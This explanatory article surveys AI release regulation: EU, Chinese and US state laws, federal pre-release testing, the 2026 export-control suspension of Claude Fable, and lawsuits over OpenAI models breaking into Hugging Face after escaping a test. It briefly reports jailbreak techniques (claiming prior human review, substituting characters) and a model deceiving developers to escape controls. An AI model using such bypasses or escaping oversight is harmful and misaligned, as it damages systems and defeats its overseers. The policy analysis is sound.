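Anthropic and OpenAI's outside evaluators can criticize a release but not stop it. Governments could, but most of the laws they have passed since ChatGPT's launch only require companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents. In June 2026, however, the US government used rules written for exports to force Claude Fable offline within a day.

### How long the first duties took

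China acted first, with rules on generative AI that took effect on August 15, 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. They require a security assessment before a company opens an influential chatbot to the Chinese public, and in practice registration with the regulator works as permission to launch. The rules did not apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China.

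Western governments took much longer.

| Law | Signed | Months after ChatGPT's launch | Main duties apply from | Months after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 13, 2024 | 18 | August 2, 2025 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | 34 | January 1, 2026 | 37 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | almost 37 | January 1, 2027 | 49 |

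The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release, but its duties for general-purpose AI models began a year later. The European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, four months before the duties began, and 800 million that October.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but that draft had no duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after chatbots became popular. Older laws already applied to ChatGPT when it launched, which allowed Italy's data protection authority to interrupt the service in 2023.

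### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

SB 53 was the first American law on developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they deploy a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

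The company does not need official approval to release the model, so no official reviews this report for that purpose. It must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For comparison, Claude Code alone brought in about $1 million in revenue every three and a half hours in February 2026.

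Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, even if it calls the release a preview. The law makes an exception for giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A company might argue that this exception covers a research preview, since the stated purpose of a preview is to learn, but the argument would be weak for an app that anyone can use for everyday tasks such as homework.

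The law partly covers companies' internal use of their models. The framework must address the risks of that use, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, except in a test designed to provoke that behavior. An event like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and began in a test, might not qualify.

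In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act under an agreement that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York has a stricter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and will have an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

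Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the other two laws as transparency legislation and says Anthropic helped pass all three. Such laws require companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. He now wants the government to be able to block a release, which he presents as a step beyond these laws.

A law with California's trigger probably would not have covered ChatGPT in 2022. GPT-3, from which GPT-3.5 descended, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train, about one three-hundredth of the threshold. A computing threshold can also miss a dangerous newer model that was trained efficiently. Like most of the companies' own rules, it does not depend on the number of users.

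### What the EU demands

The AI Act sets two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also add models below that threshold. It may consider the number of users when doing so, so the EU could in principle classify a small model because it had become popular.

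Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Most of the details of how to do this are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, rather than in the act itself. Companies that sign the code promise to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and find its own way to show that it does.

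The code does not require the AI Office to approve the report, so it does not give the office a veto over a launch. The Commission has more power after release, when it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

Under the EU's AI Act, a free preview offered to Europeans counts as putting a model on the market if the company supplies it as part of its business. Had the act applied in November 2022, ChatGPT would have been subject to at least the basic duties. The act does not cover research and testing done before a model is put on the market. It also exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The exemption for internal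 use matters more now that companies use unreleased models for months to write code and do research.

### The threshold of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act is the only major law here that imposes duties based directly on how many people use a service. The European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The service must then carry out the kind of risk assessments at issue in the Commission's Grok investigation and pay for independent audits.

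These duties begin four months after the Commission designates a service, not as soon as the service passes 45 million users. To designate it, the Commission must also decide that the service is a platform or a search engine, and a chatbot is not clearly either one.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had an average of about 41 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025. Over the next six months the average was about 120 million, almost three times the threshold. At the end of 2025 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. The number of users is the right measure, but even a prompt designation would have come long after the growth it was meant to address.

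### The federal testing agreements

No US law requires companies to let the government test a model before release. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department's testing center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. The center had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

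The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often give the center versions with safeguards weakened or removed, similar to those OpenAI uses for its own tests. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. The center concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, so it would not have been looking for problems such as GPT-4o's flattery or Bard's bad advice.

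These tests can improve a model. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that, in earlier work with Anthropic, testers found they could get past its safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. The agreements are voluntary and the center has no power to stop a release, so the headline's "subject to" is too strong.

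The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST. In April 2026, Collin Burns left after four days as its director. White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

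By November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the center in law, which would at least make it harder to rename or neglect.

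### An order that promised no licensing

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to set up a second channel that lets companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before offering them to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The limit applies to the period before the first release to partners rather than to the public, so a company that starts with a small group could still have more time before its general launch.

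Whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" depends on its hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision using a classified set of tests. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not say which companies were taking part.

The order's section on these tests (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. But it also leaves agencies the powers that other laws give them, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

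### How Claude Fable went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a way its researchers had found to bypass the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials.

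Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to the company, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, citing a national security threat they did not explain. Anthropic did not comply. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

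The letter required a license before any foreign national could use Fable, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and those living in the United States. It did not order Anthropic to switch Fable off for everyone, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users.

The alleged flaw was fairly narrow. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model the company tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

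Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending computer systems ask every day. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when officials first raised it. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that both Amazon and the NSA's reviewers had concerns.

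Both sides may be partly right. If older models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger. But officials heard on a Thursday night that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model unusually good at hacking, and they could not know by Friday whether the method could be taken further. A temporary limit was defensible for a day or two, but the 18 days it lasted are harder to justify unless the government learned something worse than Anthropic has described.

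Anthropic ended the dispute by adding a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on July 1. The administration had ruled out licensing at the start of June, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

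*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. That is true of worldwide suspensions, but Italy had cut off access to ChatGPT within the country three years earlier. The article also says the government mandated a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its wider release. Axios reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, which describes the legal position more accurately. OpenAI may still have seen little difference between a request and an order, given what had just happened to Anthropic.

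### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Commerce relied on an "is informed" letter, which export rules allow it to use to tell one company, privately and without notice, that a particular transaction now needs a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main weaknesses in how the department used the letter.

The rule that Commerce cited deals with military intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted nearly every foreigner in the world. The letter did not specify which military intelligence uses Fable made possible. Commerce also cited a broader law on interim controls for emerging technology.

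The second question is whether an export happened. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

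The government's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules also exclude the compiled form of a program, even though an expert can laboriously work out parts of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, every conversation with a model should not count as an export just because a rival can laboriously copy the model's abilities from its answers.

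Legion Legaltech, an outside company, sued over the order on June 23, a week before the government withdrew it. The order showed that the government could stop a release in one evening, but left unsettled whether it had the right to do so.

### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and pointed out that the public still did not know which models it covers or whether participating companies may share their models with other governments. A company can hardly plan for a test without knowing what counts as passing, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies the same standard to everyone.

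On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no test that a model must pass, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

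### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from Pennsylvania's attorney general, describes a separate inquiry by 15 states. The models had escaped from a test, although Pennsylvania's statement says that OpenAI "released" the model in July.

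A lawsuit can address conduct that no release rule covers, including what a company does inside its own laboratory, and can force the company to hand over documents. But a court has to work out, long after the harm, what happened, and by November OpenAI had already started selling two newer Astra models. California's suit is more like Virginia's case over Grok than like the Tesla recall, in which a regulator with technical staff got a repair in 13 days.

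When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he also obtained binding security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. These commitments could give his office a role beyond that of a plaintiff, because it can ask what the committee did before the test as well as who should pay for the damage.

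The threat of a lawsuit may make companies more careful in advance. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its own case against OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the total could be enormous if a court counted each misled customer separately. But a company can't tell from the threat of damages what standard its product must meet, and it may decide that releasing late would cost more.

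### Amodei's aviation model and Britain's compact

Dario Amodei proposes regulating frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test any model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private firm that the government licenses and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

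Amodei explains the change of mind with the Collingridge dilemma. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good rules, so Anthropic supported transparency laws that would produce evidence. Claude Mythos Preview then showed that at least the danger from hacking was real. This sequence is reasonable, but it depends on the evidence arriving while the technology is still easy to control.

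An aircraft certificate applies to a design that the manufacturer then keeps stable, but AI companies change their models every few weeks, so someone would have to decide which updates need another test. Amodei's plan would probably not have required one for the update that led GPT-4o to flatter users, since flattery is not among the four dangers.

The proposal covered only deployment. In November, after models had caused damage during testing that summer, Amodei asked for laws that could also stop training. These would include a longer version of the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out. To enforce the wait, the government would need inspectors with access to a company's internal records, because the public can't see when a training run ends.

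On the day that essay appeared, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

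An agreement that included both the United States and China would address the most common excuse for not pausing, which is that a rival will carry on. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements. The G20 compact could set common standards for incident reports fairly soon, though it is much less likely to let one country stop a release in another.

### Delay, large firms and politics

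A mandatory test would delay useful products, including some meant for safety. Moussouris argued that defenders need models that can find vulnerabilities to keep up with attackers. The length of the delay depends heavily on how the test is designed. A 30-day review may add only a week or two if government testers start while the company is still running its own tests, but it adds the full month if they start after the company has finished. A test with no deadline could last as long as officials liked.

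Testing rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million review would take 0.1 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $5 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that this could leave the public with only a few approved models. Thresholds help small companies, since a start-up below California's $500 million threshold escapes the heaviest duties, but they don't limit big companies' influence on the rules themselves. SecureWorld notes that the companies in the federal program are helping to define what counts as safe. In Fable's case, a call from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and sells competing AI services, helped get the model taken off the market.

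The danger of political misuse is real. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Burns lost his job at the testing center partly because of his links to Anthropic. The Fable order followed, and one person familiar with it told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." These events don't prove that officials acted against Fable for political reasons, and they eventually approved it. But officials issued the order without a published standard or any details of the threat, so Anthropic could not show that it was being treated unfairly.

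Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds to the concern by relaying a report that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and answer to two of Trump's advisers. ABC News notes the opposing view, that closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and attention. That may well be true, but a center that depends on the president's favor will find it harder to fail a model he likes.

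Amodei's plan limits the government's role to the four dangers and calls for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could partly meet these standards by requiring a published pass mark, written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court. The pass mark is the hardest of these to set, since no company has published one that covers every serious risk for its own releases.

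### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, publishes the AI Safety Index, an outside assessment that grades AI companies. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, and eight independent experts then graded eight companies. The indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, and plans for controlling much more capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower.

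No company scored above a D for its plans to control much more capable systems. An overall grade can hide a weakness in one area. If the six areas counted equally, a company with five As and an F would average 3.3 out of 4, roughly a B+.

Companies that disclose more tend to score higher on the index, because the graders can't see what a company keeps secret and some companies did not answer the questionnaire. A company may therefore gain more from a good document than from a good safeguard it keeps private. The grades also depend on the judgment of a small panel chosen by an organization that campaigns for stricter rules. They apply to a whole company rather than to one model, so they can't show whether a particular release is safe. They can also go out of date quickly. Two months after receiving the joint highest grade, Anthropic gave up its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models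 without adequate safeguards.
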